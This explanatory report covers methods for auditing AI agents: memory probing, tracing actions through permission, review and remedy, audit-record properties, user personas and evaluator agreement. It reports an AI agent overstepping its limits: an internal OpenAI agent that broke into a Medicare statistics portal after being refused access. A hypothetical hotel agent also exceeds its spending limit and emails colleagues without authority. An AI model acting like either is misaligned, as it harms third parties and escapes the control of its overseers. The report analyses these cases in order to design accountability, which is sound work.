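| Machinery | It understood the user's interests | 50.0% | It discarded 296 of 402 observations and never reinforced one | Intended process contradicted, understanding unresolved |
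| User | Conversations changed it | 1 of 9 agreed | It never combined its notes about itself | Intended process contradicted, change by other routes unresolved |
| User | It understood the user | 24.1% | No direct record | Unresolved |

The failure came from a small programming error. When Lita made a new observation, the software was supposed to raise the confidence assigned to a similar earlier one. It tested similarity by splitting the text at spaces and looking for at least three shared words. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as a single word and never found a match.

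Because every observation stayed at the same low confidence, the software made room for new ones by deleting the oldest. The people who used Lita most lost the most observations. The software kept 12 of 61 observations for the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 for the least talkative.

Participants could ask Lita at any time to list what it had stored about them. The list would have been accurate, but it did not reveal the deleted observations or the failure to combine them. Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that users can check an agent's claims about itself when the evidence is in its behaviour or their own experience, but not when it is in the system's internal workings. They suggest that operators report how many entries the system writes, combines and discards.

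The logs and code firmly establish that the process never ran, but it's much less clear how this affected users. The ratings came from nine colleagues and were anonymous, so nobody could check whether the people whose observations disappeared gave lower ratings. It's also uncertain how many notes a working process would have combined. When the researchers replayed Lita's 184 notes about itself with a language model judging similarity, the replay merged 25.5% of them. Two people who judged a sample of pairs agreed barely more than chance would predict, and estimates based on their judgments ranged from 37.5% to 63.0%.

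The researchers devised the classification, and its third group is the least convincing. A user can say whether they felt understood, but whether conversations changed Lita seems to depend on how it works internally. The researchers also treat the claim that Lita changed as borderline.

### Probing the hotel agent's memory

To test step 1, evaluators could set up a new account and ask the agent for a hotel by the station "because I have a heavy suitcase this time". In a later session, they would read the memory page and ask what the agent remembers in general. They would then ask whether it has saved a preference about location, and one about something they never mentioned, such as which floor the room is on. If the agent reports a preference for hotels near the station but none about the floor, it is probably remembering.

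This still wouldn't show that the preference affected the booking. To test that, the evaluators would run the same request many times with memory on and many times with it off, using a test site that takes no real payments. If the agent chose the hotel near the station much more often with memory on, the saved remark was influencing its choice. The evaluators should also read whatever the agent sends to other people. In a separate test by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini put 59 of the 83 planted attributes into emails at least once, although the current conversation hadn't mentioned them.

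A real user's account is harder to test because nobody has a list of what the agent should remember. Suppose the agent explains that it chose a hotel because the user likes to be near the station. The user can correct the agent if they remember wanting that only once, because they had a suitcase. But if the agent then says it has deleted the preference and stores nothing else about their travel, only someone with access to the memory store can check.

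## Tracing an action to permission, review and remedy

The methods described so far help someone find out what an agent did, but that knowledge may not help the user much. For example, once the free cancellation period has expired, the hotel user can only pay the tourist tax.

Some researchers think that showing users more is only a small part of what agents need. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) observe that an agent is useful because its user can stop watching. The checking then passes to the software around the model, which they call the harness. It holds the permissions, keeps the log and determines when to pause. If the harness only keeps a log, the user has to do the checking later, when they may no longer be able to change anything. The operator can point to its detailed records, while the user has to discover the mistake, prove it and deal with the consequences.

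They want the agent to stop at the few points where stopping matters rather than ask for approval more often, because people who face constant requests start to agree without reading. They also want someone to be responsible for repairs afterwards.

This is a reason to add to the earlier methods rather than drop them. A user who never hears about the tax can't dispute it, so most remedies still depend on someone noticing the problem.

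### The seven stages of the action path

A checklist might ask whether an agent has logging, human oversight and an undo command. An agent could have all three and still fail the user, for example by asking permission before it deletes a file but not before it sends a message. Shi and DiFranzo instead follow one consequential action through seven stages:

1. **Permission:** who authorised the action, which resources and people does the authority cover, and when does it expire?
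2. **Action:** which tool call made the change that matters?
3. **Trace:** what evidence connects the request to the change, and who can see it?
4. **Checkpoint:** what pauses the agent before the change, and who can refuse?
5. **Validation:** what checks the action, how independent is it of the agent, and can it stop the action?
6. **Recovery:** what can someone undo, repair or compensate for, and how soon must they act?
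7. **Contestation:** who may challenge the action, who reviews the challenge, and what remedy can follow?

The seven stages aren't meant to become separate on-screen prompts. An agent that only looks something up may need no checkpoint. The harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review Shi and DiFranzo want before it happens.

The last stage reflects a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which someone must answer to a forum that can question them, judge them and require a correction. A log can serve as evidence in that procedure but can't replace it.

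### An audit of 63 public documents

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents to see how much of this path outsiders can reconstruct. Forty-six were research papers, and the other 17 were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder rated how clearly each document described various functions of the harness. "Present" required explicit evidence and enough detail to recognise what the function did. "Partial" meant that the document mentioned a mechanism without specifying it properly.

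| Function | What the coder looked for | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation | Named tools, files or systems that the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Traces | A history or event record, not just a demonstration of the result | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint placement | A pause or review before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Validator independence | A checker separate from the agent, or with different evidence | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
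| Recovery | A way to undo or repair an outside effect; retrying didn't count | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | A way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the coder judged the function not applicable to one document.

The only document that clearly described contestability was a general framework for designing AI systems that people can challenge. None of the documents about working agents did so. Research papers and other sources showed the same imbalance. A keyword search of the texts also found it, with an average hit rate of 0.49 for terms about tools and traces and 0.11 for terms about checkpoints, independent checks, rollback or appeals.

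The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, partly because the coding rules were harder to satisfy for the later stages. A document received full credit for tool mediation if it named the browser an agent uses, but a general promise of a "human in the loop" received only partial credit unless the document said when the review happened and for which actions. Including partial descriptions, the totals are 55 for tool mediation and 60 for traces, compared with 46 for checkpoints, 40 each for independent validation and recovery, and 29 for contestability. Documents also had to describe at least one harness mechanism to enter the sample, which probably favoured tool mediation.

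Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their detail rather than as a representative sample. They report no estimate of how much a second coder would have agreed with their ratings, which matters because so many fall between "present" and "partial". Because they read only public documents, their counts don't show how many deployed agents lack these controls. A company may have an appeals process it never describes in a technical paper, or describe a control that doesn't work.

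### The path applied to the hotel booking

The payment and the calendar entry are the two steps of the hotel booking that changed something outside the agent.

| Stage | Step 5: payment | Step 6: calendar entry |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A stay costing at most €450 | An entry in the user's calendar |
| Action | Pays €438 for a stay that costs €462 | Creates a shared entry, which triggers four emails |
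| Trace | The payment and the hotel's page | The calendar program's reply, listing the emails |
| Checkpoint | None | None |
| Validation | None beyond the agent's own sum | None |
| Recovery | Free cancellation for 24 hours | The user can delete the entry but not recall the emails |
| Contestation | No stated route to the operator | No stated route for the colleagues |

Both actions go beyond what the user authorised, although the agent had the technical access to carry them out. The stored card would presumably have covered a much more expensive room. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that access to a shared calendar doesn't give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting. Such access doesn't obviously give the agent authority to email four people about a trip either.

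For bookings, they place the decisive checkpoint before the purchase and want it to show the exact itinerary, the final price and any restrictions. "Shall I proceed?" may tell the user too little. But the agent left the tax out of its total, so a separate check has to run before this checkpoint. That check must read the charges from the hotel's terms, compare the total with the limit and be able to block the payment.

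By Shi and DiFranzo's rule about repair, the calendar entry deserves a stricter check beforehand than the payment, because nobody can recall the emails.

The four colleagues are third parties, and they can't open the agent's window. Suppose one of them moves a meeting because the calendar shows that the user will be away, and the user then cancels the trip. The colleague may not know that an agent created the entry. Shi and DiFranzo would give third parties a notice with an identifier for the action, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to have the entry corrected. The notice would omit details that don't concern them, such as the price of the hotel.

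This is probably unnecessary for a calendar entry, because the colleague can ask the user. It matters more when the affected person doesn't know the user, as with a traveller whose reservation an agent cancelled by mistake. In the audit, 30 of the 63 documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but they seldom described how those people would hear about an action or challenge it.

### What a record needs to support a verdict

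The trace stage leaves open how good a record has to be. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to give. It must identify an action, describe its context, decide whether it complied with a policy, name who was responsible, and state what protects the evidence from tampering. Each part of the verdict depends on one property of the system:

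| Dimension | Auditor's question | In the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Does the record include the amount and the recipient, or only "payment made"? |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Does it show that one site timed out and the agent carried on? |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Can the auditor tell whether the stay cost more than €450? |
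| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Can they trace the emails through the calendar program to the agent and the user's request? |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Could the operator have changed it afterwards? |

Nian and colleagues define measures for each dimension. The two measures of lifecycle coverage divide a run into segments, which are unbroken stretches of steps in the same phase of the work. A segment counts as observed if the record shows that it took place and which phase it belonged to.

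- **Lifecycle Phase Coverage = observed segments / all segments**
- **Gap Burden = the combined length of the unobserved segments**, in steps or in time

The seven steps of the hotel booking form six segments: memory, search, comparison (steps 3 and 4), payment, calendar and report. If the record omits memory and comparison, coverage is 4/6 = 0.67 and the gap burden is 1 + 2 = 3 steps. Omitting memory and the calendar instead leaves coverage at 0.67 but reduces the gap burden to 1 + 1 = 2 steps.

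The second record scores better even though it doesn't show the step that notified four people, because neither measure accounts for consequences. An auditor also needs to know every phase that took place to calculate them, but a record with gaps doesn't contain that information. The measures are therefore easiest to use in tests where the evaluator already knows what happened. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a missing phase may never have happened or may not have been recorded.

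Their treatment of policies is more useful. A machine-checkable rule can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". They prove that if a rule needs a certain field and no relevant entry in the record contains it, the result is undecidable no matter how many other events the system logs. For example, if the rule is "no stay over €450 without the user's approval" and the record has no field for charges due on arrival, the correct result is "undecidable". A cruder rule that treated the €438 card payment as the full price would return "comply".

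For evidence integrity, they define four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the individual entries have no cryptographic protection.
- **Level 2:** cryptographic fingerprints link the entries, so altering one breaks the links after it.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures also let an outsider check the record without relying on the operator's system.

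Signing a record doesn't prove that nobody changed it before it was signed. A signature also doesn't make an entry true. If a recorded total of €438 leaves out the tax, signing the record doesn't correct the error.

Keeping good records appears to be technically feasible without much delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. They report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and produced signed, linked records. The records were less useful for assigning responsibility, because they identified the program that made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

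Nian and colleagues' evidence that current agents fall short is less convincing. A scan of six open-source projects produced 617 security findings, which they treat as a sign that the groundwork for auditing is missing, but security flaws aren't the same as missing records. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on another project, OpenClaw, and automatic triage classified 615 of them as likely false positives. That rate partly reflects OpenClaw's unusual design, so it may not apply to the six projects. The researchers also built all the tools behind their evidence, including Aegis, and haven't yet audited a deployed system from start to finish.

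An agent could satisfy all five dimensions without helping the hotel user. The auditor could establish that the stay exceeded the limit and that the agent had left the tax out of its total, and the user would still be €12 over budget. Nian and colleagues consider accountability achievable once an auditor can decide whether an action complied and who was responsible. Shi and DiFranzo also require someone with the power to order a correction. The five dimensions therefore work best as a detailed test of the trace stage, after which the auditor still needs to check recovery and contestation.

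### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows that a company can have evidence of an agent's action long before the affected party hears about it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had opened public and non-public files.

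This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, early morning (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
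| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

The process first failed at the permission and checkpoint stages. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the Medicare web portal refused it some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That refusal was a natural point for the agent to stop and ask a person.

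Tracing the agent's actions worked better. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing past runs, and its email described how the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. But up to 54 days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's internal record of it, and another 29 passed before the company told the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

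Some of the delay was on the government's side. OpenAI had emailed a generic inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. A notice is of little use if it doesn't reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI could have contacted the government directly.

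The harm seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government reported evidence that the agent had seen personal information. But Marles initially described the agent's contact with other government-run websites as "entirely normal", while the later timeline says that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early accounts therefore needed checking, which gives the government a reason to run its own forensic investigation even though OpenAI had already reviewed the incident.

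The case involved a company testing its own model, so it is weak evidence of how often agents that book hotels break into websites. But like the four colleagues, the agency was affected by an agent working for someone else and had no access to the trace.

### Duties to record and report

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, he said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, send regular updates and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. He accepted that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

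Mandatory reporting would address the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the weeks before, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. To address those weeks, a rule would have to require companies to review what their agents do, or to make agents stop when a system refuses them access. An Australian taskforce is considering whether anyone broke the law and whether existing law suits AI agents.

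Under the EU AI Act, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight are separate duties. Shi and DiFranzo use their seven stages to test whether an organisation's commitments affect particular actions, but they don't claim that the Act or any other legal instrument requires these stages. If a company claims human oversight, for example, there should be a point where a person can stop the payment. If it promises redress, a customer should be able to reach the people who provide it before the evidence disappears.

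Technical proposals tend to cover one part of the path from an action to permission, review and remedy. South and colleagues propose signed, machine-readable delegation tokens that specify what an agent may do. Nian and colleagues point out that such tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run. A token that limited the hotel agent to payments of up to €450 would have allowed the €438 payment. Ojewale and colleagues propose tamper-evident records that identify the people and systems responsible for training and deploying a model, but these records don't cover an agent's tool calls.

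Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure to accompany an agent. It has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. A card would let buyers compare products, although someone would still have to check the answers.

### Privacy costs of fuller records

A detailed record of an agent's work can contain a user's messages, passwords and private files, or reveal what an employee did all day. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues (2025) showing that records kept for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. Only nine of the 63 documents in Shi and DiFranzo's audit clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance.

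They propose a common action record with a separate view for each role, and reject the idea that operators should log as much as possible. A developer might see detailed errors, an auditor might see the permissions and policies in force, and the hotel user's colleague would see only the calendar entry. Every view of an action would carry the same identifier, so that people could tell they were discussing the same event.

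Separate views limit who reads the data, but the operator still holds all of it, and a breach could expose it. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting or encrypting entries, and storing cryptographic summaries in place of some content. They also cite the 8.3-millisecond delay in reply to critics who call auditing too costly or invasive, but it is relevant only to the first objection. They concede that they haven't established which privacy protections would leave a record good enough for an audit, and that full records can conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in European data protection law.

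Collecting less also has a drawback, because by their own proof a single missing field can make a rule undecidable. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which disputes it should be able to settle from the record. For a dispute about the cost of the hotel, it needs the user's limit, the hotel's listed charges, any approval and the amount paid, but not screenshots of the user's whole calendar. The colleagues are a harder case, because the operator can't help them challenge the emails unless it keeps a record of who received them.

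The operator also has to decide how long to keep each part. Someone who books in March for a stay in August may not discover the tax until they reach the front desk. If the operator deletes everything after 30 days, the user will have no evidence of what price information the agent had. The operator should keep the payment record until some time after the stay, but could delete most of the search screenshots much sooner.

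## Who the methods assume the user is

When a walkthrough concludes that "the user cannot tell" what the agent did, the conclusion holds for the user the evaluators described and may change if they describe someone else. For example, many travellers expect a tourist tax when they book a hotel, but some first hear of it at the front desk.

### The missing tax for two users

At step 3 of the hotel booking, the agent multiplied €146 by three and left out the tourist tax while the screen read "Comparing prices". One user making this request might travel every month and have paid tourist taxes often, while another might be booking a city hotel for the first time and have never heard of them.

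| Question | Frequent traveller | First-time user |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees a comparison, not the omission | Sees a comparison, not the omission |
| Interpret | Wonders whether the prices include tax | Assumes full prices |
| Judge | Not yet, because the screen shows no total | No |
| Stop or undo | Has a reason to pause the agent and ask | Sees no reason to |

The difference matters more when the final report arrives. The traveller reads "€438" and can work out that this leaves €12 for two people over three nights, or €2 per person per night. If they remember paying more than that elsewhere, they will look up the tax, and they can still cancel for free that day. The first-time user sees a number below €450 and goes back to work without checking the tax.

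A team that described only the traveller might reasonably call the missing tax a minor problem. But an experienced traveller who always adds the tax may expect a competent assistant to do the same, and so read €438 as the full price. The evaluators should write down whether they think the traveller would add the tax or assume it was included, because the verdict depends on it.

A description such as "experienced user" leaves unclear whether the person has experience with hotels or with agents. A programmer who runs agents all day may never have paid a tourist tax, and a frequent traveller may not know that an agent can email colleagues.

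### What each method takes for granted

Only the walkthrough requires evaluators to describe the user. The other methods make assumptions too, mostly without stating them.

| Method | What the user knows | Where their attention is | What they want | Who reads the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive walkthrough | Whatever the description says | Whatever the description says | What they asked for | The evaluators |
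| Decision Node Audit | Enough to understand a plain message | Mostly on the screen while the agent works | To know what the agent is doing and why | The design team, and experts who open a log |
| Comparing reports with traces | Enough to act on an accurate report | On the report | A true account | The evaluators |
| Probing memory | What they told the agent before | On the memory page, or on a question they think to ask | Control over what the agent keeps | Often only the company |
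| Tracing permission and remedy | That something went wrong, and whom to tell | On the checkpoint, and later on the dispute | A repair or compensation | Each party, in a view suited to its role |

Some of these assumptions are generous. Xu and colleagues' observer, for example, was a language model that could consult every report in full. A tired developer who skims the last report would probably do worse. Memory probing is even harder for a real user, who has to remember what they told the agent months ago.

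IEEE 7001, a technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets separate levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, certification bodies, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. A system can therefore do well for investigators and badly for users, as a hotel agent would if it kept a complete trace but gave the user only a one-line report.

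### GenderMag's five styles

Evaluators who invent a user from scratch tend to invent someone like themselves. A persona is meant to prevent this by giving them a written description of an imagined user to reason from. GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, combines personas with a cognitive walkthrough. It describes people by five problem-solving styles that research has linked to how they use software, and its three personas have these values:

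| Style | Abi | Pat | Tim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward risk | Averse | Averse | Tolerant |
| Confidence with unfamiliar technology | Lower than peers | Medium | Higher than peers |
| Motivation | Wants to get the task done | Wants to get the task done | Enjoys technology for its own sake |
| Gathering information | Comprehensive | Comprehensive | Selective |
| Learning new software | Follows a process | Tinkers and reflects | Tinkers, sometimes too much |

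A comprehensive reader gathers a lot of information before acting, while a selective one follows the first promising lead and backtracks if it fails. Risk includes wasting time on a feature that turns out to be useless, as well as compromising privacy or security.

Abi and Tim are at opposite ends of each range. The method's principle is that a design that supports both of them also supports everyone in between. This is a sensible shortcut, but a screen with a one-line summary and a forty-line log could suit Abi and Tim without suiting anyone in between.

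Evaluators choose a persona and ask three questions as they go through the task. Steine-Hanson, Hilderbrand and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing Inclusivity Bugs for Information Processing Styles and Learning Styles*, give them in roughly this form:

1. Will Abi have formed this subgoal on the way to the overall goal?
2. Will Abi know what to do at this step?
3. If Abi does the right thing, will they know that it was right and that they are making progress?

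Evaluators answer each question "yes", "no" or "maybe", and give a reason and the styles involved. A "no" or "maybe" that they tie to at least one style counts as an "inclusivity bug", a fault that particularly disadvantages people with that style.

Like the original walkthrough, these questions are about the user's own actions. For an agent, evaluators could attach the styles to the questions about noticing, interpreting, judging and stopping. In the hotel booking, Tim would probably accept "Booking" and read only the last line. Abi would want to see the total and the cancellation terms before the agent spent anything, but would have nowhere to find them. If a colleague then mentioned the calendar email, Abi might well blame themselves for choosing a wrong setting.

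The two personas need different things from a checkpoint before payment. Steine-Hanson and colleagues recommend letting people gather as much information as they want and no more, and warn that even comprehensive readers give up when this takes too long. The checkpoint could show the total and the deadline, with a breakdown that Abi can open and Tim can ignore. They also suggest adding an extra click to slow down people who tinker, which is a good reason to make Tim confirm a payment.

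### Three AI teams and 83 faults

*"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) is a study of three teams that used GenderMag on their own AI products. Team Game was explaining the moves of an AI that plays a larger version of tic-tac-toe, Team Weather predicted when cold would damage wine grapes, and Team Farm was designing a tool to schedule irrigation. All three products showed people an AI's output that they had to make sense of, though none was an agent that acts for a user.

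Every team chose Abi. One or two researchers took part in the sessions where the teams looked for faults, but only observed the sessions where the teams designed fixes. The teams found 83 faults in the information the AI presented and fixed 47 of them.

| What would go wrong for Abi | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot interpret the AI's output | 27 | 14 |
| Sees no reason to look at it | 19 | 10 |
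| Does not know what to do with it | 12 | 8 |
| Cannot connect the AI's inputs with its output | 9 | 7 |
| Needs more information | 9 | 4 |
| Cannot tell what has changed | 7 | 4 |

Some of these resemble the hotel agent's faults. Team Farm's map labelled a plot of vines "OK", and the team thought Abi would want to know why before trusting the label. They expected Abi to check the sensor graphs and never reach the next plot, which needed water. The team left this fault unfixed. A careful reader of "Booked a refundable hotel" would also want to check the claim before trusting it, but the hotel user has no graphs to check.

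Evidence that fixes helped comes from one product. In an experiment with 69 people who had no formal background in AI, half used Team Game's original version and half used the fixed one. People with the fixed version understood the AI's reasoning significantly better, and the gap between men's and women's scores narrowed. But they were not significantly better at predicting the AI's next move, which is disappointing for an audit because a supervisor needs to anticipate what an agent will do in time to stop it. The experiment compared whole versions, so it can't show which fixes made the difference. Anderson and colleagues report no such test of the other two teams' work.

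In the first five sessions, which used the original questions and found 54 of the faults, nobody considered that Abi might not believe the AI. This may be the study's most useful finding for auditors. A member of Team Game pointed out that when ordinary software goes wrong, the fault lies with the user or the interface, but an AI can also be wrong. The team suggested splitting the walkthrough into two branches, one for a persona who believes the output and one for a persona who doubts it.

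The first version put the split after the user's action, which confused Team Farm. The second version moved it earlier, to the question of what the persona would do next. Team Weather then found that a grower who doubted a forecast had nothing to click on. "The assumption is that you believe me," one member said of their usual way of designing.

The hotel agent fails in the same place, because a frequent traveller who doubts the €438 has no price breakdown to open. The doubting branch had only two sessions, so its value is far from established, but it seems well worth including because it adds just one question to each step.

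The choice of persona also limits the results. All three teams used only Abi to save time, which by the method's own principle completes only half of the evaluation. A selective, confident reader who accepts a wrong total without looking further is more like Tim, and no team looked for the faults that would cause problems for him.

### Do the personas stereotype?

One objection is that a persona called Abigail who lacks confidence with computers repeats a stereotype about women, even if the intentions are good. Evaluators might reason from their beliefs about women instead of from the persona's description.

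The reply is that the analysis depends on the persona's five styles. Teams can change the persona's age, job, location and pronouns, but not these styles. Team Farm's Abi was a 49-year-old male farm manager, while Team Game's was a 27-year-old female engineer. A fault counts if it would cause trouble for someone who is averse to risk or unsure of their skills, whatever their gender. The link to gender is statistical, since in several studies women reported more of Abi's styles than men did, on average.

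I think the reply is a better defense of the findings than of the names. If the findings come from the personas' styles, a team could write "risk-averse, comprehensive reader" at the top of the form instead of a name and lose nothing from the analysis. A memorable character may help people keep someone else's perspective for an hour, but Anderson and colleagues didn't compare the personas with a plain list of styles.

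Bundling five styles into one person is also a problem because someone can be averse to risk and still love tinkering, and many people's styles probably vary with the task. Beckefeld and Detjen (2026), in *NeuroDivSim*, make a similar point about people with ADHD or dyslexia, whose needs differ too much for a diagnosis to describe their behaviour. Their design tool represents traits such as sensitivity to distraction separately, so a designer can change one without changing the others.

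The styles also don't cover whether the user knows about tourist taxes, can see the screen, or is looking at another window when a message appears. A persona for auditing an agent needs these facts as well.

### People using an agent for the first time

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* studied 31 people, 23 of them men, who often used chatbots but had never used an agent. Its results are a check on what evaluators imagine newcomers would do. In hour-long video sessions, each participant attempted two tasks with Operator or Manus. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making a slide deck, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

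Most participants got reasonable results from tasks the researchers had chosen to be easy. But 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot, and many didn't recognise them as errors. When an error occurred, Operator usually froze without a message, and participants blamed the website, their own computer's security settings, or themselves. "I didn't realize it was failing," said one, who thought this might be their own ignorance. GenderMag would predict this self-blame for Abi, although the researchers didn't measure anyone's problem-solving styles.

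Some misunderstandings would be hard for an experienced evaluator to foresee. When Operator asked people to press "Take Over" to sign in to Google Slides, some thought it was asking them to make the slides. One said it was like giving someone a job and having it thrown back. An evaluator who knows what the button does could easily miss the problem.

Participants also disagreed about how much they wanted to see, which a description of a single user would hide. Three of the participants named in the paper preferred to see only the final output, while three others wanted progress updates so they could monitor the agent. Both groups found the logs hard to read because the important moments looked the same as everything else.

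Satisfaction ratings were a rough guide at best. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning and 69.8 for slides, the task on which websites often blocked it. The ratings dropped where the agent struggled, but a designer couldn't learn from them that users had misunderstood why it struggled.

These participants lived in the United States, were relatively young, and described what they saw aloud to an interviewer who asked what they thought was happening. Someone using an agent alone and paying it little attention would probably miss more.

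### What changes with experience

Developers have much better data on experienced users than outside researchers do. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that as users gain experience, they let the agent approve more of its own actions but also interrupt it more often. According to anonymous notes on the study published at jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rose from 20% to over 40%, and interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. The notes are a weak source for exact figures, but Digital Watch also reports both increases.

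One reading is that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something looks wrong. That would make them quite different from the first-time user and the pilot who monitors continuously.

The data also fit more ordinary explanations. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, acknowledges that some people may be changing a default setting that never suited them. Interruptions may also rise because automatic approval does. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt it. People with hundreds of sessions are also a self-selected group, since they liked the product enough to keep using it.

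An approval is also weak evidence that anyone read the request, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, as the company says, so a high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that an evaluator shouldn't assume a user who approves a payment knows the price.

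That announcement also made automatic mode the default for Claude Code on several plans. An audit that assumes the user approves each action would therefore describe only those users on these plans who had changed their settings to require approval.

### Users who cannot see the screen

Calling a step observable because it appears on the screen assumes that the user can see it. *Morae* (2025) criticizes existing agents for relying on users to follow the agent's actions visually and understand their context. The project began with a field study in which four blind or low-vision people used an open-source agent for real tasks.

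The resulting agent, *Morae*, pauses when the user's preference is unclear and asks them to choose. Users can also verify the outcome of each task. In the hotel booking, *Morae* would probably pause at step 4, where two hotels matched and the user had never said how long they wanted to be able to cancel. It might not pause at step 3, because the user's limit of €450 was clear and the agent got the total wrong.

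The rest of the walkthrough also changes for a blind user with a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen aloud. A sighted user who looks over from another window might see "Searching hotels" turn into "Comparing prices", but a blind user will hear the change only if the developer has marked the message for announcement. The stop button is no longer "in plain view", so the user has to find it with the keyboard while the agent keeps working. Announcing every action would also cause problems, because speech takes time and the user may be listening to something else.

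Four people can reveal a barrier but not how common it is. Sighted evaluators shouldn't try to fill that gap by closing their eyes. Beckefeld and Detjen point to research in which people mistook brief simulations of a disability for the experience of living with it. They also cite evidence that faults found with accessibility guidelines don't necessarily match the problems disabled users have. Personas are therefore a particularly poor substitute for asking disabled users in this part of an audit.

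### How far evaluators agree

Even with the same persona, evaluators may reach different verdicts. In *The Evaluator Effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001) reviewed 11 studies of cognitive walkthroughs, heuristic evaluations and think-aloud user tests. The average agreement between any two evaluators using the same method on the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. None of the three methods was consistently better than the others.

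The measure is the number of problems that both evaluators found divided by the number that at least one found. If one evaluator finds eight problems in the hotel booking, another finds six, and four are the same, they agree on 4 out of 10, or 40%.

The disagreement extended to experienced evaluators and to serious problems, so training alone won't remove it. Hertzum and Jacobsen blame vague goals, vague procedures and vague ideas of what counts as a problem. They recommend using several evaluators, which is easy when the material is a saved trace. For the hotel booking, each evaluator could fill in the table alone before the group meets. A step they disagree on, such as whether the user would remember who shares the calendar, is a good candidate for a quick test with real people.

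Anderson and colleagues report 84% agreement between two researchers, but on the narrower task of sorting faults the teams had already found into six types. The figure doesn't measure whether two teams with the same persona would find the same faults.

### Language models in the user's place

A language model could cheaply repeat a walkthrough hundreds of times. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) tested how closely the results would match people's. The test used a language-learning app and a travel-booking app, with six tasks in each, such as finding an outdoor day trip in Amsterdam and saving it. Five people tried each app. GPT-4 went through each app five times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went through each three times.

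The models worked from screenshots. One copy of the model played the user and said what it would press and why, while another played the researcher running the session.

| Measure | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps in completed tasks | 10.37 | 7.56 | 7.50 |
| Distance from the best paths (0 = identical) | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
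| Average number of likely trouble spots reported | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Altogether, the people reported 10 trouble spots, and the models reported three across 16 runs. The models were better than the people at using the apps but much worse at identifying trouble spots, which is the purpose of a walkthrough.

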